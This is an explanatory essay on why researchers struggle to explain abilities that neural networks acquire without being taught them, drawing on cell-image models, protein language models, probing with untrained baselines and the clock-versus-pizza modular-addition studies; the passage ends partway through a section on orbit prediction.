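# Why it is hard to explain how an AI model came to know something it was not taught

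## How a model can learn what nobody taught it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from examples rather than from steps written out by its developers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs score well on some task, such as recognising a face or finishing a sentence. Occasionally a trained network turns out to have an ability that nobody set as a task. For example, a network trained only to fill in missing parts of microscope pictures of cells might also hold information about how atoms are arranged in the molecules inside those cells, although no atom is visible in any of the pictures. Tests are needed to find out how much of this information existing networks of this kind hold. If a network does pass such tests, its developers may be unable to say how it gets the answer or how it acquired the ability,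 even though they built it and have every number in it.

### Weights, activations and training

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness values of a picture's pixels. The first layer multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results in many different combinations, and passes each sum through a simple rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results with its own weights, and the last layer produces the output. The intermediate results are called activations. The finished network uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time.

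A single unit with two inputs can show the arithmetic. The inputs are two pixels with brightness 0.8 and 0.2, and the weights are 1.5 and −2. The activation is then 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.8. If the right output is 1, the squared difference, a common error score, is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Calculus gives the rate at which this score would fall as each weight rises: 0.32 for the first weight and 0.08 for the second, which has less effect because its pixel is darker. Raising each weight by one tenth of its rate gives 1.532 and −1.992. The output rises to about 0.827, and the error drops from 0.04 to 0.03.

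Training repeats this step over and over, on many examples and for all the weights at once. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the error score, ∇L for the list of rates at which the score changes with each weight, and η for the size of the step (0.1 in the example). The starting weights are random, so the first outputs are useless. For a language model, which learns by predicting the next word of a text, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) puts the number of small changes in the trillions.

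### A task without labels

An error score needs a right answer to compare the output with. People can supply one by labelling each example, but expert labels are slow and expensive to produce. Self-supervised learning avoids the need for these labels by making the task out of the data. Some methods alter one image in two ways and train the network to treat both versions alike, as *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) describes. Another method hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this works well when the hidden share is large, for example 75%. A small gap would be too easy, because the network could fill it by extending the neighbouring pixels.

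*3D Masked Autoencoders are Robust Learners of Volumetric and Multimodal Cellular Representations* (Kardoost, Gleiter and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to human cells. The pictures came from a collection in which biologists had attached a fluorescent tag to each of 1,310 proteins, one at a time, and photographed the cells at a series of depths. Each picture is therefore a three-dimensional block with two channels, one for the tagged protein and one for the cell nucleus. The researchers cut each block into 4,840 patches and hid three quarters of them at random. The network received the visible patches and had to predict the brightness values of the rest. Its error score was the average of (predicted brightness − true brightness)² over the hidden patches. Nobody had to label anything, because the true brightness was already in the picture.

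A network trained to fill in hidden patches of a cell image can also learn where a protein is in the cell. If a hidden patch lies near the edge of the nucleus, the network can predict its brightness better when the visible patches have already shown that the protein gathers inside the nucleus rather than in the surrounding fluid. The protein's location is not part of the task, but information about it lowers the prediction error, and training favours whatever lowers that error.

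Kardoost and colleagues then tested for that information. They froze the weights and trained a small separate classifier to predict, from the network's activations, which of 17 compartments of the cell the protein occupies. They used labels only at this stage. One version of their model also used data about the proteins' chemical make-up, but a version trained on images alone still scored 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. Given a correct pairing of picture and compartment and an incorrect one, the classifier scores the correct pairing higher about 94 times in 100. The researchers tested it on proteins kept out of its training. They did not report the same test on a network with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the score depends on what the network learned and how much the raw pixels would have been enough to achieve.

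Other groups have run the same kind of training on a far larger scale. One earlier project used 93 million cell images and 256 high-end graphics processors, according to *Efficient Cell Painting Image Representation Learning via Cross-Well Aligned Masked Siamese Network* (2025).

### What developers choose and what training finds

Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of a deep learning system: the architecture (the plan of the layers), the data, the task with its error score, and the learning rule. People choose all four, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In the cell example, people chose six layers to process the visible patches and four to rebuild the picture, the size of a patch, the share to hide, and ten passes through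 the data. None of these choices contains a rule for telling one compartment from another. If the finished network has such a rule, it formed through many small corrections during training and exists only as a pattern in the weights.

The choices do affect the result. Kardoost and colleagues trained one network on the full depth of each picture and another on a flattened version, then tested whether each network's activations could help predict which proteins interact. The average score was about 0.78 for the flattened pictures and 0.84 for the full ones. The researchers attribute this kind of advantage to the extra spatial context, which is plausible. But nobody decided how the better network would use the depth, and the comparison measures only the effect of including it.

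Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and error value at any moment of training, which is more than a biologist can do with a brain. They attribute the difficulty of explaining a network's method to complexity. The weights interact, so changing one alters the effect of many others. The AI company OpenAI explains in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that each unit in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most units seem to do several unrelated jobs. A complete printout of the weights would contain the network's whole method, but no person could follow it.

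### From a protein's atoms to its place in the cell

Some biology helps explain how pictures of cells could carry information about atoms. Proteins are the molecules that do much of a cell's chemical work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence*, describes them as strings of amino acids, small building blocks that generally come in 20 kinds. A string may have tens of amino acids or several thousand. It folds into a three-dimensional arrangement of atoms that gives the protein its function, such as forming part of a muscle or speeding up a chemical reaction.

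The biochemist Christian Anfinsen concluded in 1961 that a protein's amino acid sequence alone determines how it folds. Predicting the fold from the sequence remained very hard, partly because a string of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10⁴⁷ shapes. AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement for most of the proteins in a 2020 competition. Its developers had deliberately taught it to predict structure by training it on databases of known sequences and structures, whereas a network trained only on pictures of cells gets no such training.

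The pictures show where in the cell a protein sits, but they are too coarse to show its structure directly. In the data that Kardoost and colleagues used, one pixel covers 0.2 micrometres, more than a thousand times the distance between two bonded atoms. However, a protein's fold has some influence on its location. Cells sort proteins using signals in the amino acid string, usually stretches of 15 to 20 amino acids. In some proteins, including some that belong in the nucleus, the signal takes shape only when folding brings distant parts of the string together, according to teaching material from JoVE, a publisher of science videos. The fold also affects what a protein can bind to. For such reasons, *Improving Protein Subcellular Location Classification by Incorporating Three-Dimensional Structure Information* adds structural data when predicting a protein's location, whereas most earlier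 methods used the sequence alone.

A protein's location is only loosely linked to its fold, though. *The subcellular organisation of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a study of baker's yeast, notes that many factors control location and that they are poorly understood. Some proteins reach their place by attaching to a partner, and many move when conditions change. A tag of four amino acids at the end of the string can be enough to keep a protein in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside the cell, but it reveals little about the shape of the rest of the protein. Proteins with different folds can therefore look alike under the microscope. A picture contains at most weak and ambiguous evidence of the fold, and training encourages the model to use that evidence only where it helps predict the hidden pixels.

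### Two questions about one ability

Barez and colleagues define interpretability as research into what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, as opposed to work that only records its outputs. It covers two questions. The first is about the mechanism, which is the sequence of internal steps by which the trained model turns an input into an output. The second is about the learning route, which is the series of internal changes through which training produced the ability.

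OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, so that few connections remained to trace. In Python, quoted text must end with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In one model, the researchers could follow the whole computation that chooses the closing mark. The model first records single and double marks separately. An early layer turns this record into two signals, one for the presence of any quotation mark and one for its type. A later layer copies the type of the opening mark to the current position, and the model outputs the matching mark. The few connections that carry out these steps could still do the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and deleting them made the model fail.

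For this one task, that explains the mechanism well, but not how the model learned it. The model may have begun by always choosing the more common mark and learned to look back much later. Or it may first have learned which mark each file tended to use, since programmers tend to use one style throughout, and dropped this shortcut when it proved unreliable. Either route could produce the same few connections.

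Tracking how an ability developed during training can leave the explanation just as incomplete. Suppose the developers had saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights partway through training, after every thousand steps, and had tested each copy on unfinished pieces of text. They might find that the model chose the closing mark at random for a long time and then, within a few checkpoints, almost always chose correctly. They would know when the ability appeared, but not whether the finished model looks back for the opening mark or goes by the style of the file.

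Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research treats the trained model as a fixed object. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticised this habit in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She drew a comparison with biology, where an organ such as the human tailbone makes little sense without its evolutionary past. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, she gave the example of networks that sort images into classes. These networks develop units that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, but they performed better when researchers prevented the units from forming during training. A researcher who looks only at the finished network may therefore assume these units are essential and build an account of its mechanism around a part it does not need.

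Saphra does not claim that every question about a model requires studying its training history. A study of the finished model can show that a certain unit responds to a certain property. Claims about cause need experiments whether or not anyone has observed the training.

A model's answers also don't reliably reveal how it was trained. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports 20 experiments on pairs of networks that were trained differently at first and then given the same training. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal patterns of activations still differed depending on their earlier training. In a longer test, the difference remained after 50,000 further steps of shared training.

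Outsiders seldom get the records they need to study how a model learned something. A few public families of language models, such as Pythia, come with their checkpoints. Companies that allow some access to the inside of their models rarely release checkpoints, Saphra told Quanta Magazine, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model. A single run is weak evidence of how an ability forms, because small accidents early in training can send a model in a direction from which it does not recover.

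## Capability: what cell-image and protein models have been shown to know

A capability is something a model can do reliably on new inputs. A high test score does not show that a model has one, because a model can often reach the right answer for a simpler reason. Suppose a cell-image model, a network trained on microscope pictures of cells, appears to know how a protein's atoms are arranged. Before asking how it learned this, researchers need to check that it gives correct answers for proteins outside its training data, and that simpler information, such as where the protein sits in the cell, would not produce the same answers.

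### What a light microscope can show

Light spreads as it passes through a lens, so two points that are very close together merge into one blur. The smallest distance that an ordinary light microscope can resolve is about

d = λ / (2 NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres and a lens with an aperture of 1.25, d is 200 nanometres, at least a thousand times the distance between bonded atoms. Even a whole protein is typically only about 5 nanometres across, so 40 of them could lie in a row within a single blur.

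The light in a fluorescence picture comes from a tag or dye attached to the protein, not from the protein's own atoms. The picture shows roughly how much of the protein is at each place.

The pictures can therefore carry information about a protein's atomic structure only through correlation. Atomic structure is loosely linked to location, and it may also affect how much of the protein a cell keeps or which larger structures the protein joins. A model could use these correlations to guess at atomic structure, but the guess would tend to fail for proteins whose structure and location are not related in the usual way.

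Electron tomography gives a model much finer detail than light microscopy does, because electrons have a far shorter wavelength than visible light. Researchers freeze a cell, image a thin slice of it with an electron microscope at many angles, and compute a three-dimensional picture. By averaging many copies of the same molecule, they can approach atomic detail for some large and common ones, such as ribosomes, which build proteins. A model that learned about atomic structure from these images would be less surprising, since they partly show it.

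No published study appears to show that a model trained only on ordinary light-microscope pictures of cells can recover the coordinates of a protein's atoms, so the guiding example remains hypothetical. The closest real results concern where a protein is located and which partners it works with.

### What cell-image models have learned

Kobayashi, Cheveralls and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised deep learning encodes high-resolution features of protein subcellular localization*, trained a network called cytoself on pictures of 1,311 tagged proteins. The pictures came from OpenCell, the collection that Kardoost and colleagues later used. The network had to compress each picture, then use the compressed version to rebuild the picture and identify which protein it showed. The researchers were interested in the compressed version, which is a representation, meaning a pattern of activations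 that encodes information about the input.

Biologists had assigned some of the proteins to a single compartment of the cell, and for 88% of these, the representation was most similar to the average representation for that compartment. The representations also contained information about protein complexes, groups of proteins that bind together and work as a unit. When the correlation between a protein and its closest match was above 0.95, the two belonged to the same complex 83% of the time. Manuel Leonetti, one of the senior researchers, said in CZ Biohub's *What New Cell Biology Can AI Reveal Just by Looking at Images* that the network captured far more detail about location than the team had expected.

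The training data included other pictures of the same proteins, so these percentages do not measure how well cytoself handles proteins it has not seen. The researchers also tested it on FAM241A, a protein of unknown function that was absent from the training data. Its representation most resembled those of proteins in the endoplasmic reticulum, and a laboratory experiment confirmed that location. This is a stricter test, although it covers only one protein.

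Whether a protein belongs to a complex depends partly on its structure, because the proteins in a complex have to fit together. But knowing that two proteins bind is not enough to determine the position of any atom in either one.

Cytoself learned from protein identifiers as well as pictures. Kobayashi and colleagues retrained it several times, leaving out a different part each time, and scored how clearly the known complexes formed separate clusters. The full network scored 5.96, compared with 5.38 without the pictures of the cell nucleus and 1.26 without the task of identifying the protein. The identifiers were arbitrary and contained no information about location or structure, but they linked different pictures of the same protein, which encouraged the network to ignore irrelevant differences between cells.

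Gupta, Wefers and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *SubCell*, using pictures of 1.1 million cells and 13,141 proteins. Standard methods, including the masked training that Kardoost and colleagues used, captured cell shapes well but protein locations less well. Results improved when the researchers also rewarded the network for giving similar representations to cells stained for the same protein.

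The researchers then grouped 9,543 proteins by the similarity of their representations. Some groups matched large complexes, such as the ribosome. Others contained both little-studied proteins and proteins known to work in cilia, the hair-like structures on many cells. The researchers stained cells that have cilia and found several of the little-studied proteins in the cilia, including TAF1A, which nobody had previously linked to them. The patterns the network had learned therefore led to a correct prediction that went beyond the existing labels.

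Two of SubCell's results count against the idea that it also learned much about folds. One comes from a comparison with ESM2, a protein language model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. ESM2's representations contain considerable information about structure. If SubCell's did too, pairs of proteins that were similar in one model should tend to be similar in the other. Gupta and colleagues found no correlation between the two models' similarities.

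They also examined pairs of paralogs, which are genes that descend from the same ancestral gene. These usually produce proteins with similar folds, but SubCell gave the two proteins very different representations, even when both still did the same job in the cell.

Neither result rules out a small amount of structural information, because comparing whole representations can miss something that affects only a small part of them. A more sensitive test would use a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a property (here, the fold) from the network's activations.

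BPoD's *Life Simulator* (2026) describes ProtiCelli, a model trained on 1.23 million microscope pictures. Given a picture of a cell with only basic landmarks stained, it can predict the distribution of any of 12,800 proteins. It produces this prediction as another microscope picture, so it too shows where a protein is, not its atomic structure.

### Other sources of a correct answer

If a system that works with cell pictures passed a test of structural knowledge, the knowledge might have come from a part other than its image model. PUPS, developed at MIT, Harvard and the Broad Institute, predicts where a protein will be in a particular cell. According to MIT's *With AI, researchers predict the location of virtually any protein* (2025), the user supplies the protein's amino acid sequence and three pictures of the cell, with the nucleus, microtubules and endoplasmic reticulum stained. A protein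 language model processes the sequence, an image model processes the pictures, and a final part draws the predicted location.

PUPS can make predictions for proteins that were not in its training data. The three pictures do not show the protein, so PUPS's only information about a new protein is its sequence. If researchers found structural information inside PUPS, it would most likely have come from the sequence model.

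Sequence information can also enter during training. Kardoost and colleagues trained one version of their network to make its representation of a protein's pictures resemble ESM2's representation of the same protein. The weights of a network trained this way could contain structural information from sequences, even if the network later received only pictures. Researchers therefore have to check what a model learned from, as well as what it takes as input, before calling it image-only.

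Sometimes a capability comes from a combination of models. Gupta and colleagues merged SubCell's representations with ESM2's and tested whether proteins known to interact were more similar than other pairs. Their measure, Cliff's delta, is the chance that an interacting pair is more similar than another pair, minus the chance that it is less similar. On one database of interactions, Cliff's delta was 0.09 for ESM2 alone, 0.18 for SubCell alone and 0.40 for the two together. The combined score is higher than the sum of the other two, so it would be misleading to credit either model with the whole ability.

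Some of the knowledge can also come from the test. A probe for protein folds learns from proteins whose folds are known. It might learn from them that proteins in a certain compartment often have a certain fold, and then use the network only to find the compartment. The risk is greater if the test includes close relatives of those proteins, because relatives often share both a fold and a location. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping whole protein families out of the probe's training.

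A model may also rely on a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in one collection of pictures for an irrelevant reason. For example, pictures taken in the same session may share a background brightness. Isselmann, Göksu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization*, classified individual cells by finding the most similar labelled cells. They concluded that technical rather than biological similarities between pictures accounted for a substantial part of the score.

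Even a real ability to locate proteins may need little knowledge of cells. *Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (Isselmann, Göksu and Weinmann, 2026) compared networks trained on different sets of images. A classifier fitted to each network's activations assigned OpenCell proteins to 17 compartments. The results were measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false assignments. The network trained on OpenCell itself scored 0.631, while networks trained on a larger microscopy collection or on 1.2 million everyday photographs scored up to 0.688.

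The network trained on OpenCell may have done worse because OpenCell provided only 6,301 images for this study. The other network learned nothing about proteins from the photographs it was trained on. It probably did well because general visual features, such as edges and textures, also help describe cells, and because the classifier learned the compartments from labels.

### Accounting for location: an invented example

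This invented example shows how much a simple comparison can change the meaning of a score. Researchers want to know whether a cell-image model's representation contains information about membrane-spanning helices, which are coiled stretches of about 20 amino acids that run through a membrane and hold a protein in place. The researchers have 1,000 proteins, 300 of which contain such a helix.

Answering "no" for all 1,000 proteins is correct 70% of the time. A probe that uses the model's representation is correct 90% of the time, which seems to show that the model learned something about structure.

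However, proteins with these helices sit in membranes, and the pictures show roughly where a protein sits. Suppose the researchers use location alone and answer "yes" for every protein found at a membrane. This rule is right about 240 of the 300 proteins that have a helix and 640 of the 700 that do not, for a total of 880 correct answers, or 88%. The probe classifies 200 more proteins correctly than always guessing "no", but only 20 more than the location rule.

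| Method | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Lead over guessing "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "no" | 700 | – |
| Location alone | 880 | 180 |
| Model's representation | 900 | 200 |

The difference of 20 is stronger evidence that the probe is better if the two methods rarely disagree. If the probe corrects 25 of the rule's mistakes and makes 5 new ones, luck is a very unlikely explanation. If it corrects 70 and makes 50 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 20 about one time in twelve.

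A reliable gain could still come from location, because the representation might distinguish places within a compartment that the rule treats as one. A better test would use proteins whose location does not predict their structure. Some proteins stay at a membrane through a fatty anchor or by binding another protein, and have no helix running through the membrane. The researchers could compare these with proteins from the same membrane that do have such a helix and are equally common in the cell. If the probe could still tell the two groups apart, location and abundance would no longer be good explanations. Even then, the result would only show that the model can help answer a yes-or-no question about one helix, which is far less information than a set of atomic coordinates.

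### Comparing trained and untrained networks

Another useful comparison is with an untrained baseline, the same network with random weights, because nothing it can do comes from learning. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) used untrained baselines to examine several common tests of microscopy models. One of the researchers worked for Valence Labs, part of Recursion, which developed some of the models in the study.

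The first test used RxRx3-core, a public collection of cell pictures. Svatko and colleagues selected pictures of cells in which one of 736 genes had been switched off. If two genes work together, switching off either one should change the cell in a similar way. For each model, they combined the representations of ten pictures per gene into a profile and measured the similarity between every pair of profiles. They then took the most similar 5% of pairs and counted how many of the relationships known from the literature were among them. Choosing pairs at random would find about 5% of the known relationships.

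| Method | Share of known relationships found |
|---|---|
| Simple statistics of pixel brightness | 16% |
| CellProfiler, which uses measurements designed by people | 17% |
| Untrained network (a large vision transformer) | 19% |
| OpenPhenom, a network trained on cell pictures | 20% |

Each result varied by one or two percentage points between repetitions, so the test could not clearly distinguish OpenPhenom from the untrained network. The brightness statistics did not depend on the layout of the picture, but using them still identified three times as many relationships as expected by chance.

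A network with random weights can do this because its filters still respond differently to bright and dim areas, or to smooth and grainy ones, so different pictures produce different numbers. If switching off either of two related genes makes cells dimmer or grainier in the same way, their profiles will be similar. Svatko and colleagues found that trained and untrained vision transformers ranked the gene pairs in much the same order, which suggests that both relied on largely the same signal.

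The averages also combine very different results. Small untrained transformers found about 32% of the relationships in CORUM, a database of protein complexes, so some information about complexes is available in these images without any learning. They found only about 5% of the relationships in Reactome, a database of biological pathways, which is no better than chance.

This is a reason to compare other models with untrained baselines when they appear to recognise complexes. It does not show that cytoself's training was unnecessary, because cytoself used a different kind of image and its score fell sharply when the researchers removed one of its training tasks. *PIFiA*, another study of protein images, did compare its trained network with a randomly initialised copy.

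Training made a clearer difference on JUMP-CP, a collection of images of cells treated with chemical compounds. Svatko and colleagues used eight compounds that seven laboratories had each tested. They ranked samples by how similar their profiles were to that of one treated sample, and checked whether those treated with the same compound came first. Overall, trained networks did better than either untrained networks or pixel statistics.

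Some compounds had so little visible effect that no model could recognise them, while others had such an obvious effect that untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones. At least one compound was hard to recognise without a trained network, which is good evidence that training had made the network sensitive to subtler changes.

The benefit of training also depends on the task. In a smaller test with 43 mechanisms of drug action, OpenPhenom matched samples of the same compound 37.8% of the time, against 30.5% for a single layer of random filters. For different compounds with the same mechanism, OpenPhenom scored 11.4% and the random layer 12.8%. Chance would give 5% in both cases. Training helped the network recognise a repeated treatment, but there was no sign that it helped the network recognise a biological mechanism shared by different treatments.

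Two larger models, MAE-L/8 and MAE-G/8, found about 1.5 times as many of the known relationships in RxRx3-core as the other models did. Recursion had trained them on large private collections of similar pictures, so their advantage is evidence that training can add something even on this test. But the company had released only their representations of the RxRx3-core pictures, not their weights, so Svatko and colleagues could not compare the models' layers or try the models on other collections. It remains unclear what the larger models learned and whether it would carry over to different pictures.

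The study also tested how well models could predict the activity of 50 genes from pictures of tumour tissue. For colon cancer, a method that used only the number of cells in each picture reached an average correlation of 0.30 with the measured activity, while the best trained model reached 0.38. For kidney cancer, the figures were 0.11 and 0.37. A model could therefore get most of the way to the best colon cancer score by counting cells, but would need much more information from the pictures to do the same for kidney cancer.

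### Protein language models

Protein language models are the best-documented case of networks that acquired structural information without being trained to predict structure. The main example is the ESM family, which includes ESM2. Biohub (2026), the research organisation whose scientists built cytoself, has released a newer model, ESMC. It learned by predicting the amino acids in about 2.8 billion protein sequences. These sequences are strings of letters with no coordinates, but they are much better evidence of structure than cell images are, because a protein's sequence largely determines its fold and evolution leaves traces of which amino acids touch.

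Training on sequences alone gives ESMC a representation of each protein, but not a three-dimensional model of it. Researchers can use a simple probe to test how much structural information the representation contains. Probes fitted to earlier ESM models using a small number of known structures could predict which amino acids touch in other proteins. A simple probe could not have learned how proteins fold in general from so few examples, so most of the information must have come from the language model.

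Biohub uses a second system, ESMFold2, to convert ESMC's representations into three-dimensional structures with atomic positions. Like AlphaFold2, a system of this kind has to learn from known structures, because sequences contain no coordinates. Biohub did not list the training structures in its announcement. A correct prediction from ESMFold2 reflects both what ESMC learned from sequences and what the structure module learned from known structures, so it does not show that ESMC learned the complete structure from sequences.

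Researchers could help separate the two by training the same structure module twice, once with ESMC's representations and once with those of an ESMC copy that has random weights. The difference in accuracy would measure what ESMC's training on sequences had contributed.

Biohub also reported a comparison between ESMFold2 and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold normally uses an alignment, a set of related sequences lined up to show which positions vary together. Even without an alignment, ESMFold2 was better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. This suggests that ESMC's representations already contain much of the evolutionary information that an alignment would supply. The evidence is weaker than a comparison with an untrained baseline would provide, because ESMFold2 and AlphaFold 3 also differ in other ways.

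There is stronger evidence that the complete system works on new inputs. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that would bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology, then made the proteins and tested them in the laboratory. Between 36% and 88% of the small proteins bound to their targets, as did 15% to 29% of the antibody-based designs. The successful designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so the system is unlikely to have copied known proteins. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* notes that any medical use would need further safety testing. The binding experiments show what ESMC and the structure module can do together, but they cannot show how much of that ability came from sequences alone.

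## Behaviour: why the same answers can come from different inner workings

A model's behaviour is the observable outputs it gives for the inputs it receives. Behaviour can show that a model has a capability, but it is much weaker evidence of the mechanism behind that capability. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

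The argument for treating behaviour as weak evidence has three premises:

1. A test covers only some of the inputs a model could receive.
2. Different internal computations can produce the same outputs for every input in a test.
3. Training does not reliably produce the computation that a person would expect.

If different inner workings can produce the same answers, nobody can work out a model's mechanism from its behaviour alone. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

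Suppose two cell-image models both identify which of 1,000 test proteins have a helix running through a membrane. One model responds to the bright outline that a membrane protein makes at the edge of the cell. The other responds to a grainy texture that happens to accompany these helices in the test pictures. The models would give different answers for a protein that had the outline without the texture, but the test may not include one.

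### How much a test can cover

A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Almost all of these pictures would be noise, but there are still far too many that could come from a microscope to test them all. Asking a language model to explain its own reasoning does not solve this problem, because the explanation is just another output.

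Some tasks are small enough to test completely. If a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and a researcher can try them all in moments. Even if the network gets every answer right, the test doesn't show how it adds, because more than one computation produces the same answers.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition starts again from zero after reaching a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. With 12 hours, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks that had learned modular addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. They described two methods that both begin by placing the numbers at equal steps around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

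The clock method adds the angles. Here, 300° + 90° = 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1. A network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and has to multiply these to add two angles A and B:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two positions. For 10 and 3, this point lies on a line that passes through the centre of the circle at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the answer. The halfway points for other pairs that add up to 1, such as 0 and 1 or 5 and 8, lie on the same line. Each answer has its own line, and the areas closest to each line divide the disc into slices like those of a pizza. The network finds the answer by identifying which slice contains the halfway point.

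The point can lie on either side of the centre, so the network needs a calculation that gives the same result for both. If t is the angle of the point, one option is

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The left-hand side stays the same when the point moves to the opposite side. Doubling the angle of the line gives the angle of the answer. An ordinary layer can compute an absolute value by replacing negative numbers with zero in both x and −x, then adding the results. The pizza method therefore doesn't need to multiply the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that real networks use a more complicated version of this approximation.

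Both methods then give each possible answer c a score, and the answer with the highest score wins. If a and b are the inputs and w is the angle of one step, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The formulas share a part that is highest when c is the correct answer. The pizza formula also multiplies this part by the distance of the halfway point from the centre. This extra factor reduces every answer's score by the same proportion, so it usually doesn't change which answer scores highest, but its size depends on the difference between the two inputs.

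| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Correct answer | Its clock score | Its pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

For 10 + 3, the correct answer scores 0.13 higher than the next-best answers with the clock method, but only 0.03 higher with the pizza method. The pizza method fails for 1 + 7 because the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so the point halfway between them is the centre. It fails for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 for the same reason, although the three sums have different answers.

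With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and with six it got them all. Their main example of a clock network also got every sum right, so even testing every possible sum could not tell the two networks apart by their final answers.

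### When finer observations help

An observer who can see the scores as well as the answers has more evidence about a network's inner workings. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between the inputs. Their measure is 0 if the difference fully determines the score and close to 1 if it has no effect. The measure was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

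The researchers then isolated one circle at a time inside the pizza network. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. This supported the conclusion that the network used the pizza method, as its behaviour had suggested.

The choice of method seemed to depend on attention, a detail of the design that sets how much each input contributes to the next step and lets the network multiply quantities. Networks with normal attention tended towards the clock method. When the researchers fixed attention so that both inputs always contributed equally, the networks tended towards the pizza method. However, only 34% of the one-layer networks in the main experiments placed the numbers on clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left how those networks worked for future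 study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and pizza networks work differently. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and examined the first layer after attention. The clock method should produce a ring of points there and the pizza method a filled disc, but both networks produced the disc. They also trained hundreds of new networks and found the two designs almost indistinguishable. They concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

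They also found that activity inside both kinds of network depended on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence as the distinguishing feature of the pizza method. The pattern of scores differs between the two example networks, but this may not mean that they use two separate methods.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both networks follow the same general plan, though they differ in detail. Each circle narrows down the possible answers, and only the correct answer fits all the circles well. The plan resembles a classical theorem about remainders. For example, someone who knows the remainders that an hour on the clock leaves when divided by 3 and by 4 can work out the hour.

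It is still mathematically true that two different methods can give the same answers, but this dispute weakens the evidence that ordinary training produces both. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied a third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations together, and found that its activations formed the surface of a doughnut rather than a disc. But they count both shapes as members of one family, because the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut. Whether two networks share a mechanism can therefore depend on how detailed the description is.

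### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Even when many computations could do a task, training might still favour the one that people regard as the true explanation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits very accurately without explaining them. Isaac Newton later derived them from more general laws, including the law of gravitation:

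F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses, m₁ and m₂, and falls with the square of the distance r between them. Unlike Kepler's description, this law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits.

The researchers generated 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict what came next in each sequence. In solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

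They then trained the model further on a small number of examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A model that already used Newton's law should learn this quickly. For our solar system, the researchers supplied the correct force for 1% of the positions, but the model predicted the rest poorly.

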